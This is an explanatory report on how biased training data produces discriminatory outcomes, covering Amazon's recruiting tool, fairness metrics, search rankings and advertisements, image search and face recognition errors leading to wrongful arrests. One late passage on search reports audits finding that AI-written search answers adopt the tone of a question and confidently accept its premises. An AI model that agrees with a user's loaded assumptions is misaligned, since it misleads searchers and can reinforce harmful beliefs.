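# Biased training data and discriminatory outcomes in search, policing and welfare systems

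## How a model learns from records, and where bias can enter

Search engines, police forces and welfare agencies use statistical models to rank, score or select people and information. Many of these models come from machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from a large set of past cases, called training data, and can then apply it to new ones. People recorded those cases for their own purposes and often under unequal conditions, so a model can carry old inequalities into new decisions. Researchers and journalists have documented systems that treated people differently by race, gender, sexual orientation or origin, a problem usually called algorithmic bias.

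Three books brought the subject to a general readership. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former Wall Street analyst, published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. Scientific American's review of the book lists three features that her harmful models share: opacity (outsiders cannot inspect the model), scale (it affects large numbers of people) and damage (it hurts some of them). Her examples include teacher assessment, credit scores and criminal sentencing. Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) covers search engines, and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) covers American public services for the poor. Some of the systems in these books used no training data and followed rules that people had written, so those cases can prove that an automated system did harm but not that biased data caused it.

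### Amazon's recruiting tool

Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning most relevant to this report, needs examples with the answers attached. Each example has features, which are the model's inputs, and a label, which is the recorded answer. For a spam filter, the features are the words and sender of an e-mail, and the label is "spam" or "not spam". During training, the program predicts each example's label from its features, compares the prediction with the recorded answer, and adjusts the weight it gives each feature to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and the resulting weights make up the model.

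In 2014, Amazon began building a machine-learning tool to rate job candidates from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data were résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

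By 2015 Amazon had found that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to neutralise these terms but could not rule out that other terms would have the same effect, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

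Amazon's models could learn to penalize the word "women's" without an engineer entering a preference for men, because training gives a negative weight to a word that appears less often among the examples with good outcomes than among the rest. Dastin does not report which label the models learned from. The label matters because a shortage of women does not produce the penalty by itself. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired one in ten of each. The word "women's" would then be unrelated to who was hired, and training on those decisions would give it little or no weight. So either past recruiters had chosen women less often, or the tool scored résumés by their similarity to a mostly male collection. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union took the second view in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writing that a tool that looks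 for such similarity is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

The case is weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and that Amazon closed the project while the results were still this poor. The episode does show that a model can detect gender from ordinary résumés.

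### The steps of building a dataset

Much of the vocabulary for tracing such faults comes from two papers. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines how data mining can disadvantage groups that American employment law protects, even when nobody intends it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sets out seven such sources in its 2021 version. Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "data is biased" because it treats a dataset as a finished object and hides the process that produced it.

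Historical bias, one of their seven sources, exists before anyone collects data. It arises when the records are accurate and complete but the world they describe is unequal. For example, programs that learn the meanings of words from large bodies of text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.

The builders of a model first choose its target, the quantity the model will predict. An employer who wants "good" employees has to choa proxy, something measurable that stands in for "good". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses punctuality as an example. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and unreliable buses will make them late more often. A model that predicts lateness will then rank them lower, even if they do the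 job better than their colleagues. Suresh and Guttag class a poor proxy as a form of measurement bias. The term is also used more narrowly, for distortion that arises because the same behaviour is recorded differently for different groups. This narrower sense matters more for the policing and welfare cases.

Selection bias arises when some people are more likely than others to enter the dataset. A hospital has test results only for patients whom doctors thought ill enough to test. Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* points out that a court deciding on bail can learn what happened after release only for defendants whom earlier judges released. Suresh and Guttag use the wider term "representation bias", which also covers records from the wrong place or period, and groups that are small. Pregnant people may make up 5 per cent of adults aged 18 to 40, so even a perfectly representative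 sample of that population would include few of them.

Features can introduce bias when they are too coarse. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which Barocas and Selbst prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of the reputation of an applicant's university. Employers rely on it because it is free to find out, though it may be a poor guide to skill. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so an employer who relies on reputation will overlook able applicants from those groups more often. More detailed information would help, but collecting it costs money.

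Features and labels can also depend on how closely something is monitored. Suresh and Guttag imagine a company that counts errors at several factories and inspects one of them more often than the others. Inspectors find more errors there, and the higher count seems to justify even more inspections, which raise the count again. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's output determines which new data its builders collect.

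Labels are most suspect when they record someone's judgment. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications and trained it on admission files from earlier years. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it reproduced the choices of the earlier selectors. Collecting more files of the same kind would not have helped. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical researchers. The first finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds more records of women who had heart attacks. The second finds that his hiring model rates women low, but adding more women's résumés changes nothing because his labels are ratings by people who had undervalued women.

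Builders clean and filter records before training a model. In Suresh and Guttag's example of a loan model, the builders fill gaps in credit histories with estimates and merge detailed occupations into broad categories. Suppose that recent immigrants have more gaps than other applicants. Their records would then contain more estimates, which is a kind of measurement bias. Deleting the incomplete records instead would create selection bias, though neither choice is explicitly about immigrants.

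Training itself can add distortions. Aggregation bias arises when a model applies one rule to groups for whom the same feature means different things. For example, a phrase that reads as a threat in most tweets may be a local rapper's lyric when young people in Chicago use it. Learning bias arises from the choice of what to optimise. For instance, shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run can reduce its accuracy mainly on rarer kinds of case.

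The last step is testing. Out of 1,000 loan records, the builders might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Evaluation bias enters if the test cases do not resemble the people on whom an organisation will use the model. Overall accuracy can also hide poor results for a minority. If a model is right for 95 per cent of a majority and 60 per cent of a minority that makes up a tenth of the test set, its overall accuracy is still 91.5 per cent. A test set taken from the same records as the training data shares their faults, so the medical school's program would have scored well against the decisions of the selectors it copied. An organisation may also use a model for a purpose that even a sound test did not cover. Suresh and Guttag's seventh source, deployment bias, includes cases where courts use a tool for predicting future crime to help set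 the length of a sentence.

### Why deleting race or gender does not remove them

Leaving race or gender out of the features tends not to remove the bias, as an invented example shows. An employer has records of 100 men and 100 women who applied for a job. Past managers considered only gender, and hired 50 of the men and 20 of the women. Of the applicants, 60 women and 10 men had taken a career break.

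If the employer deletes gender from the records but keeps the career break, a model will learn that a break lowers an applicant's chances, although no manager took it into account. The managers hired 17 of the 70 people with a break (12 women and 5 men), or 24 per cent, and 53 of the 130 without one (8 women and 45 men), or 41 per cent. If the employer then interviews only people without a break, 90 of the men and 40 of the women get through. The break has become a proxy by correlation, meaning that it stands in for gender although nobody chose it for that purpose.

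Deleting the break as well may not be enough. The textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* explains that several features, each only weakly related to gender, can together predict it accurately. Builders cannot foresee every such combination. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil describes the LSI-R, a questionnaire some American states use to score convicted people's risk of reoffending. It has no question about race, but it includes one about a person's first involvement with the police. O'Neil relates that question to figures from the New York Civil Liberties Union, which found that black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 per cent of the city's population but 40.6 per cent of the people police stopped and frisked. More than nine in ten of the people stopped were innocent. O'Neil writes that with so much detail on each prisoner, a question about race would be "almost superfluous".

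Deleting a sensitive attribute such as gender can even make outcomes worse. In a worked hiring example, Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss* removed gender and left experience as the only feature. Accuracy fell from 77 to 74 per cent, and women made up a smaller share of the selected candidates. This is probably because the model could no longer interpret the same number of years of experience differently for men and women.

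Proxies are hard to give up because many of them are useful for prediction. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It dropped the feature because neighbourhoods in the United States are racially segregated, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which a feature's correlation with race becomes too strong, or at which the feature is useful enough to justify that correlation.

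### Measuring errors in two groups

Whether a model treats two groups differently depends partly on what one counts. In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that may contain an error, and later checks all 1,000 claims by hand to find out which ones do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Claims with an error | 100 | 200 |
| Claims without an error | 400 | 300 |
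| Flagged correctly | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 60 | 120 |
| Base rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 200 / 500 = 40% |
| Flagging rate | 120 / 500 = 24% | 240 / 500 = 48% |
| False positive rate | 60 / 400 = 15% | 120 / 300 = 40% |
| False positive share | 60 / 500 = 12% | 120 / 500 = 24% |
| Precision | 60 / 120 = 50% | 120 / 240 = 50% |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the thing the model predicts, and the flagging rate is the share that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people whose claims were in order. The false positive share is the number of these wrongly flagged people divided by the size of the whole group, so it is lower than the false positive rate when some claims contain errors and some correct ones get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged correctly.

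The agency could correctly say that the model is equally precise for both groups, since half of its flags are right in each. A claimant in group B who had done nothing wrong could also correctly object that their risk of being flagged was 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for an innocent claimant in group A. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot have equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates all at once. Researchers proved this during a dispute over reoffending scores.

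The table also requires the truth about everyone, which agencies rarely have. An agency that checks only flagged claims can work out its flagging rate and its precision, but not its false positive rate, because it does not know how many of the unflagged claims were in order. For that it needs to check a random sample, meaning cases picked by chance, so that the results describe the whole population.

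### Models and the people they replace

Deciding whether to use a model takes more than knowing its error rates, and O'Neil's critics have a good point here. Collins (2017), in *Cathy O’Neil’s Weapons of Math Destruction*, objects that O'Neil dwells on the errors of models and says little about those of the judges, bank managers and interviewers the models replace. Her stories are mostly about false positives, which are easy to see. A lender who turns down a reliable borrower on a whim never finds out that the decision was a mistake. Collins would compare the alternatives and choose the better one, while remembering that it may still be bad.

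O'Neil gives the example of ZestFinance, a payday lender that typically charged 60 per cent less than the industry standard. It did so by using every proxy for creditworthiness it could find, including whether applicants used capital letters correctly on the application form. O'Neil complains that people with poor spelling pay more. Collins asks about the borrowers who get cheaper loans, and doubts that even those who pay more would do better at another payday lender.

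The objection only partly answers O'Neil's case. It is strongest when the label records something that happened independently of the decision-makers, such as whether a borrower repaid. When the label is a past human decision, as at the medical school, agreement with the records shows only that the model has copied the people it was supposed to improve on. Collins also accepts O'Neil's point about scale. When lenders each judged applicants in their own way, an applicant misjudged by one could try another, but if they all buy the same score, one error can lead every lender to reject that person.

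## Search engines: rankings learned from links, clicks and advertising

A search ranking reaches far more people than a lender's score. *Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018) cites Pew surveys showing that in 2012, 83 per cent of Americans who used search engines used Google, and 73 per cent of search users said that most or all of what they found was accurate. Search engines also have unusual training data, because they learn largely from the web itself and from their users' behaviour. Both change constantly, so the results a researcher records one week may be gone the next.

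### What Noble searched for

In 2009 a friend told Noble to search Google for "black girls". The results shocked her, but she took them for an aberration. In spring 2011 she repeated the search while looking for something to interest her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and Google returned a page of pornography. She had expected her own search history, which was full of Black feminist texts, to change the results, but it had not.

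On 18 September 2011 she saved the first page of results. Five of the first ten sexualised Black girls, although the query contained no word such as "sex" or "porn". Three others were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls, and another belonged to a British band of white men who call themselves Black Girls.

Noble also recorded suggestions from autocomplete, the feature that offers ways to complete a search as the user types. In January 2013, the suggestions for "why are black women so" included "angry", "loud" and "lazy", but also "attractive" and "confident". That October, a United Nations campaign printed real suggestions over pictures of women's mouths. Those for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves".

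By August 2012 pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", though it still appeared in searches for Latina and Asian girls. When a reporter from the technology site Digital Trends interviewed Noble in 2018, the reporter's top result for "black girls" was Black Girls Code, a group that teaches programming.

Google's advertising tools changed more slowly. The Markup (2020) entered "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers, and got 435 suggestions. Google's filter marked 203 of them as adult, and many of the rest would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for Black, Latino and Asian boys, were also pornographic. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions. After The Markup contacted Google, the company apparently blocked every combination of a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys", much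 as it had blocked a label when Google Photos mislabelled Black people.

Noble closely reads a small number of saved pages. They prove that these results appeared repeatedly over about two years, but they don't show what share of users saw them. The Markup's test is better for comparing groups because The Markup put the same question to the same tool eight times and changed only the group.

### From a query to a ranking

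Before anyone types a query, search engines use programs called crawlers to follow links from page to page and record the words on each page in an index. A page that no other page links to may never enter the index. This selection bias affects groups that publish little or whose sites few others link to.

The engine then has to decide which of the matching pages matter most. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, took their answer from the counting of academic citations. They treated a link as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. Their formula, PageRank, imagines a reader who clicks on links at random and sometimes jumps to a random page. A page's score is the probability of finding the reader there. In its usual form, for a web of N pages, the score of page A is:

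PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C is the number of outgoing links on each. The constant d, often 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a link instead of jumping. A page with a score of 0.10 and five outgoing links therefore adds 0.85 × 0.10 / 5 = 0.017 to each page it links to.

The formula gives the same credit to a link that recommends a page and a link that attacks it. Noble adds that scholars review an article before others can cite it, while nobody checks a web page before links to it count. People can also create links to manipulate the results. By 2005 pranksters had linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush so often that a search for the phrase led to him. *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal* (Howard, 2018), an interview with Noble, includes her example of the neo-Nazi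 group Stormfront, which controlled the address martinlutherking.org for years and used it to spread misinformation from near the top of the results.

Search engines can also learn rankings from clicks. The engine can record which results people choose for a query and move those results up, so each click works as a label that the user never meant to give. These clicks are pooled across everyone who types the same words. If most people who type "black girls" want pornography, the engine will learn to rank it highly for that query, even when a child is searching. People also tend to click on the results they see first, which creates a feedback loop. A page that starts near the top collects the clicks that keep it there, while a page far down the list gets few clicks even if people would have wanted it.

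Google also pays people to grade samples of results against written guidelines, and its engineers use the grades to compare versions of the ranking. The guidelines, the graders' judgment and the choice of queries can all distort these comparisons. If the sample contains few queries about a minority, a bad result for that group will hardly affect the average grade. Written rules can also contain contestable judgments. Noble cites an interview by the researcher Sarah T. Roberts with a content moderator at a large technology company, whose internal policy did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. The moderator objected repeatedly, but the company kept the rule.

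Advertisements come from a separate auction. An advertiser chooses search terms, supplies one or more ad texts and bids an amount to pay for each click. Google usually shows the highest bidder first. Its tools also suggest further search terms, which can be offensive. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases*, an advertiser who typed "White people ruin" in 2017 was offered "black people ruin neighborhoods". Google let BuzzFeed's test campaign go live.

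Researchers outside Google can clear a browser's history to rule out personalisation, and can change one word of a query to see how the results change. But they cannot tell whether a page is at the top because of links, clicks or a rule that an engineer wrote, since Google keeps the weights secret.

### Noble's explanation and its rivals

Noble mainly argues that Google ranks pages in its own commercial interest and that the results reflect its advertisers' values. She finds support in the paper that Brin and Page wrote as graduate students. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". She also cites a 2010 report by Consumer Watchdog, which accused Google of placing its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above competitors'.

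Neither source shows that pornography companies bought their places in the unpaid results for "black girls". Google sells advertisements separately, and a site can reach the top of the unpaid results without paying Google, through search engine optimisation, which means rewriting pages and arranging links to raise a site's rank. Noble knew the practice from her years in advertising, where, she told Digital Trends' *Can an algorithm be racist?*, people discussed "how to game Google for our clients". Pornography is a large online business with a strong commercial reason to invest in optimisation, and Black girls had no comparable industry working for them. Noble's commercial argument is more convincing when based on optimisation, because it doesn't depend on Google favouring advertisers. It is still an inference, because she has no record of who optimised which page.

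A simpler explanation is that the results reflected what people wanted. Google used this defence in Germany when Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former president, sued over search suggestions that linked her name to prostitution. The company argued that the terms came from algorithms "based on searches from previous users, not by Google itself". Noble partly agrees, and told Howard that men looking for pornography "over-determine" what a search for girls and women returns. But she objects that a minority can never outnumber the majority, even in searches about itself, and that a company is responsible for the results if it designs a system to follow the majority.

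If popularity explains the results, it must also explain why they differ between groups. Noble's students consistently found tamer results for "white girls". One possible reason is that pornography sites use race as a category for Black women but seldom mention it for white women, so the word "black" is more closely associated with pornography than "white" is. The bias would then be in the words publishers chose, before anyone clicked. Keyword Planner's empty list for "white girls" needs another explanation, because it is hard to believe that nobody ever searched for phrases containing those words. Someone at Google had probably blocked those terms and left the others open, but Google did not explain the empty list.

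LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, gave The Markup a third explanation, that pornography companies had produced more content that Google could connect with "black girls" than anyone writing for young Black women had. She wanted Google to change its tool, but also wanted Black-owned businesses to publish more. Noble replied that many Black communities were already online and that search engines "didn't quite seem to sync up" with them. Noble's results page from September 2011 partly supports her, since it includes three suitable blogs. Google changed the results soon after Noble criticised them in *Bitch* magazine in 2012, which suggests a change in ranking more than a sudden growth in supply, although the company made no official statement.

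A shortage of other pages is a more plausible explanation for the results of loaded phrases. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, had searched for "black on white crime" and found white supremacist material. People who write pages around that phrase often believe in the idea behind it, so an engine that matches words will favour their pages even if it handles links and clicks faultlessly.

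### Advertisements that suggest an arrest

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her own name brought up the advertisement "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The company behind it, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. Sweeney tested whether this was a pattern in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Of the photographs she could find, 88 per cent of those for the Black-associated names showed Black people, and 96 per cent of those for the white-associated names showed white people.

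In September and October 2012 she searched for every full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which carried Google's advertisements, and cleared the browser's stored data before each search. Several companies sold criminal records, but on Reuters.com only Instant Checkmate's advertisements used the word "arrest".

| | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
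| Reuters.com: Instant Checkmate advertisements | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com: Instant Checkmate advertisements | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Chance would produce a difference as large as the one on Reuters less than once in a thousand times. The paper is inconsistent about the number of "arrest" advertisements on Reuters, since these figures add up to 599 but another passage counts 544. Some individual names were exceptions. "Dustin", a white-associated name, drew the word "arrest" in 81 per cent of cases on Reuters, while "Imani", a Black-associated name, drew neutral text in 75 per cent. The gap also appeared among professionals, whom Sweeney found through degrees such as a PhD or MBA, at 63 to 47 per cent on Reuters.

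Her percentages compare only the wording of advertisements that appeared. On Google.com, the larger difference was in whether an advertisement appeared at all. For every 100 Black-associated names she searched, about 40 advertisements suggesting an arrest appeared, compared with about 4 for every 100 white-associated names.

Arrest records do not explain the pattern. Instant Checkmate's database held arrest records for three women called Jill, yet searches for their names brought up neutral ad text. In the BBC's *Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names*, Google said that it "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had supplied the same ad texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names.

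If both companies were right, readers' clicks are a likely cause. Google lets an advertiser submit several texts for the same search, shows them equally often at first, and then shows those that get more clicks more often. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the "arrest" text gets 6 clicks per 100 views for one group of names and the neutral text gets 5. If each round of learning multiplies a text's share by its click rate, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. After ten rounds, a slight prejudice among readers has raised the ratio to about 6.2 to 1, and the "arrest" text fills 86 per cent of the places. Google's actual rule is not public, and Sweeney leaves the cause open. She also considers that the advertiser might have supplied different texts after all, or that Google's method of storing advertisements for quick delivery led it to show some of them more often.

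Digital Trends describes a comparable case involving sexual orientation. Google's app store suggested that people who downloaded Grindr, a social app for gay men, also downloaded an app for locating sex offenders. Digital Trends attributes this to associations the system had learned rather than to a prejudiced programmer, though here too the underlying records were not public.

### Image search and hiring

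In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google image results from July 2013 with the real workforce. They counted the women in the top 100 results for a range of jobs and found that women were under-represented overall and that the pictures exaggerated existing stereotypes. For example, a job in which 70 per cent of workers are men might have 80 per cent men in its pictures.

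They also tested whether this affects people who see the results. Participants estimated how many women worked in an occupation, looked at altered sets of search results and later estimated again. On average, the pictures determined about 7 per cent of the second estimate. Someone who had guessed 40 per cent women and then saw pictures with 20 per cent would lower their estimate to between 38 and 39 per cent. The effect of one viewing was small, and the experiment could establish it only for the short term. People see such pictures repeatedly, but the study did not measure how the effects add up.

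Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 52 countries and examined the first 100 pictures. Countries with greater gender inequality had a larger share of men in the results. This correlation does not separate the effect of local web pages from the effect of local users' clicks.

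In the second part of their work, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed Americans image results for unfamiliar job titles. Participants who saw sets with more men were more likely to say they would hire a man, while those who saw more balanced sets made more equal judgments and chose a woman more often. Vlasceanu and Amodio describe "a cycle of bias propagation between society, AI, and users", and the experiment supports one step in that cycle, from pictures to choices. Unfamiliar titles probably made this step easier to detect, because participants had little other information. An employer who knows the job and has read the applications may be harder to influence.

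### Matching the web or the world

A search engine that learns from users' approval can learn to exaggerate stereotypes. Kay and colleagues found that people rated image results more highly when the pictures fitted the stereotype of the occupation. If Google trains its ranking on clicks or ratings, a stereotyped set of pictures can rank above an accurate one. The fault would then lie in the training target, because users don't always prefer accurate results.

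Accuracy is only one possible standard for search results. In several countries, women make up well under half of the people shown in Google image searches about politicians. That is too few compared with the population, but it may accurately reflect a parliament in which most members are men. Sean Munson, who co-wrote the occupations study, told the University of Washington (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions, but that he would feel better if they were "making conscious choices". No statistic can determine which ten pages a search for "black girls" should return, so someone has to decide.

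Google has intervened in its search results, though it often presents them as automatic. When Jewish groups complained that a search for "Jew" returned anti-Semitic pages, the company said that computers had produced the ranking and advised people to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead. In 2012, Noble still found a mixture of anti-Semitic and informative sites in the results. Google did remove pages in Germany and France, where the law forbids the sale of neo-Nazi material. In 2002, Benjamin Edelman and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard found that it was filtering results in both countries without telling users what was missing. Noble uses this case to show that Google can intervene when it has to, but she also objects to the secrecy. Her two complaints conflict only if corrections have to be hidden. By 2020 Google's position had shifted somewhat, and its spokesperson agreed with The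 Markup that stereotypes in the broader culture can become enshrined in its algorithms.

Search engines now also use language models to write answers, and much of the auditing of these answers concerns other kinds of bias and error. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studies when Google's written summaries appear, how good their sources are and whether the summaries represent those sources faithfully. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) tests whether AI search favours well-known brands. The work closest to Noble's concerns looks at how the wording of a question affects the answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a study of answers on baby care and pregnancy, reviews earlier audits in which AI-written answers took on the mood of the question and confidently agreed with its assumptions. Someone who searches for a phrase like Roof's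 could therefore receive a single fluent answer that accepts its premise, whereas an older search page would at least have listed several sites.

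## Face recognition: groups missing from the photographs

Google has also blocked terms to deal with a failure in its photo app. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had filed pictures of himself and a friend under "Gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. For the Wired article *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, Simonite (2018) tested the app on 40,000 pictures that included many animals. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing. Grant and Hill (2023), in the New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, reported that the block was still in place eight years after the incident. Two former Google employees told them that the company had trained the model on too few photographs of Black people.

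Google Photos sorted pictures by what they showed, which it could do without identifying the people in them. Face recognition has to tell one person from another, so it needs different training data and makes different errors.

### How software compares faces

Developers train a face recognition model on photographs labelled with the identity of the person shown, usually several pictures each of many thousands of people. The model turns every face into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights so that two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The finished model can then compare people who were never in the training data. A common measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

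s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between different people but also rejects more pairs that show the same person.

If the training data contain few people from some group, the model has few examples to learn from when telling them apart, and the vectors for their faces may end up too close together. Even slight crowding can make false matches much more common. In an invented example, scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average is 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B. At a threshold of 0.60, strangers in group B match by mistake 4.6 times as often as those in group A. At 0.70, false matches are much rarer in both groups,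 but the ratio rises to more than 7.

Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with a single stored picture, as when someone unlocks a phone. A false positive lets a stranger in. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a picture called the probe with every picture in a gallery, and a false positive can make someone in the gallery a suspect. The risk of a false positive grows with the size of the gallery. If each comparison with a stranger had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, independently of the others, a search of 180,000 pictures would produce at least one false match 16 per cent of the time, and a search of 19 million would almost always produce one.

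The best-known figures on bias in face recognition come from gender classifiers, though people often quote them without mentioning this. A gender classifier labels a single face, as do programs meant to guess sexual orientation from photographs. It does not compare one face with another.

### Gender Shades and the second test

Those figures come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two older benchmarks, the shared test sets developers use to compare their systems. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, so misclassifying 35 per cent of them would add just 1.5 percentage points to a classifier's overall error rate.

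Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Annotators graded each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun. A dermatologist settled the final grades. The study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which put 46 per cent of the people in the darker group.

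| Share given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South African members alone, in case the photographs from Africa were worse than those from the Nordic countries, and found the same pattern.

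Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17.0 per cent at IBM. It was 31.4 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos. Public criticism probably pushed the first three companies to act, though they may have been improving their products anyway.

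IBM had meanwhile run its own test on a similar set of politicians and reported an error rate of only 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. Amazon objected more strongly. Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud division, said Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of the product, and that nobody could judge face recognition by testing gender classification.

Amazon's second point was correct. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested whether the same photographs cause both kinds of error. It found that two strangers were less likely to be falsely matched when the software had got one person's gender wrong. But Amazon's objection did not show that its face recognition treated groups equally, which would have required a test of face recognition itself.

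### The American government's tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published such a test in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, run on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, border crossings, and applications for visas and immigration benefits.

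In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Most algorithms produced the highest rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men. False negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

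Many algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In one-to-many searches, many algorithms produced the most false positives for Black women, but a few of the most accurate showed no difference between groups that NIST could detect.

A newer, more extreme figure appears in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a seller of face-comparison software. The article quotes the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure probably comes from NIST's continuing tests, which sort people into the same categories. It compares two extremes out of many groups and doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would still be only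 about one in 28,000.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Hill (2020) reconstructed the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. The state police had run a face recognition search on a still from the shop's surveillance video, and the software returned Williams's driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed a set of pictures including his to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out.

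That identification added almost no evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a person comparing his photograph with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on the basis of a face recognition result alone, or of a line-up that followed directly from one.

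Face recognition errors had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Most of the people misidentified were not white, though one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. Nine cases are too few to estimate an error rate for any group, and they include only arrests where somebody found out that police had used the software. The paper also describes false matches at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, where staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

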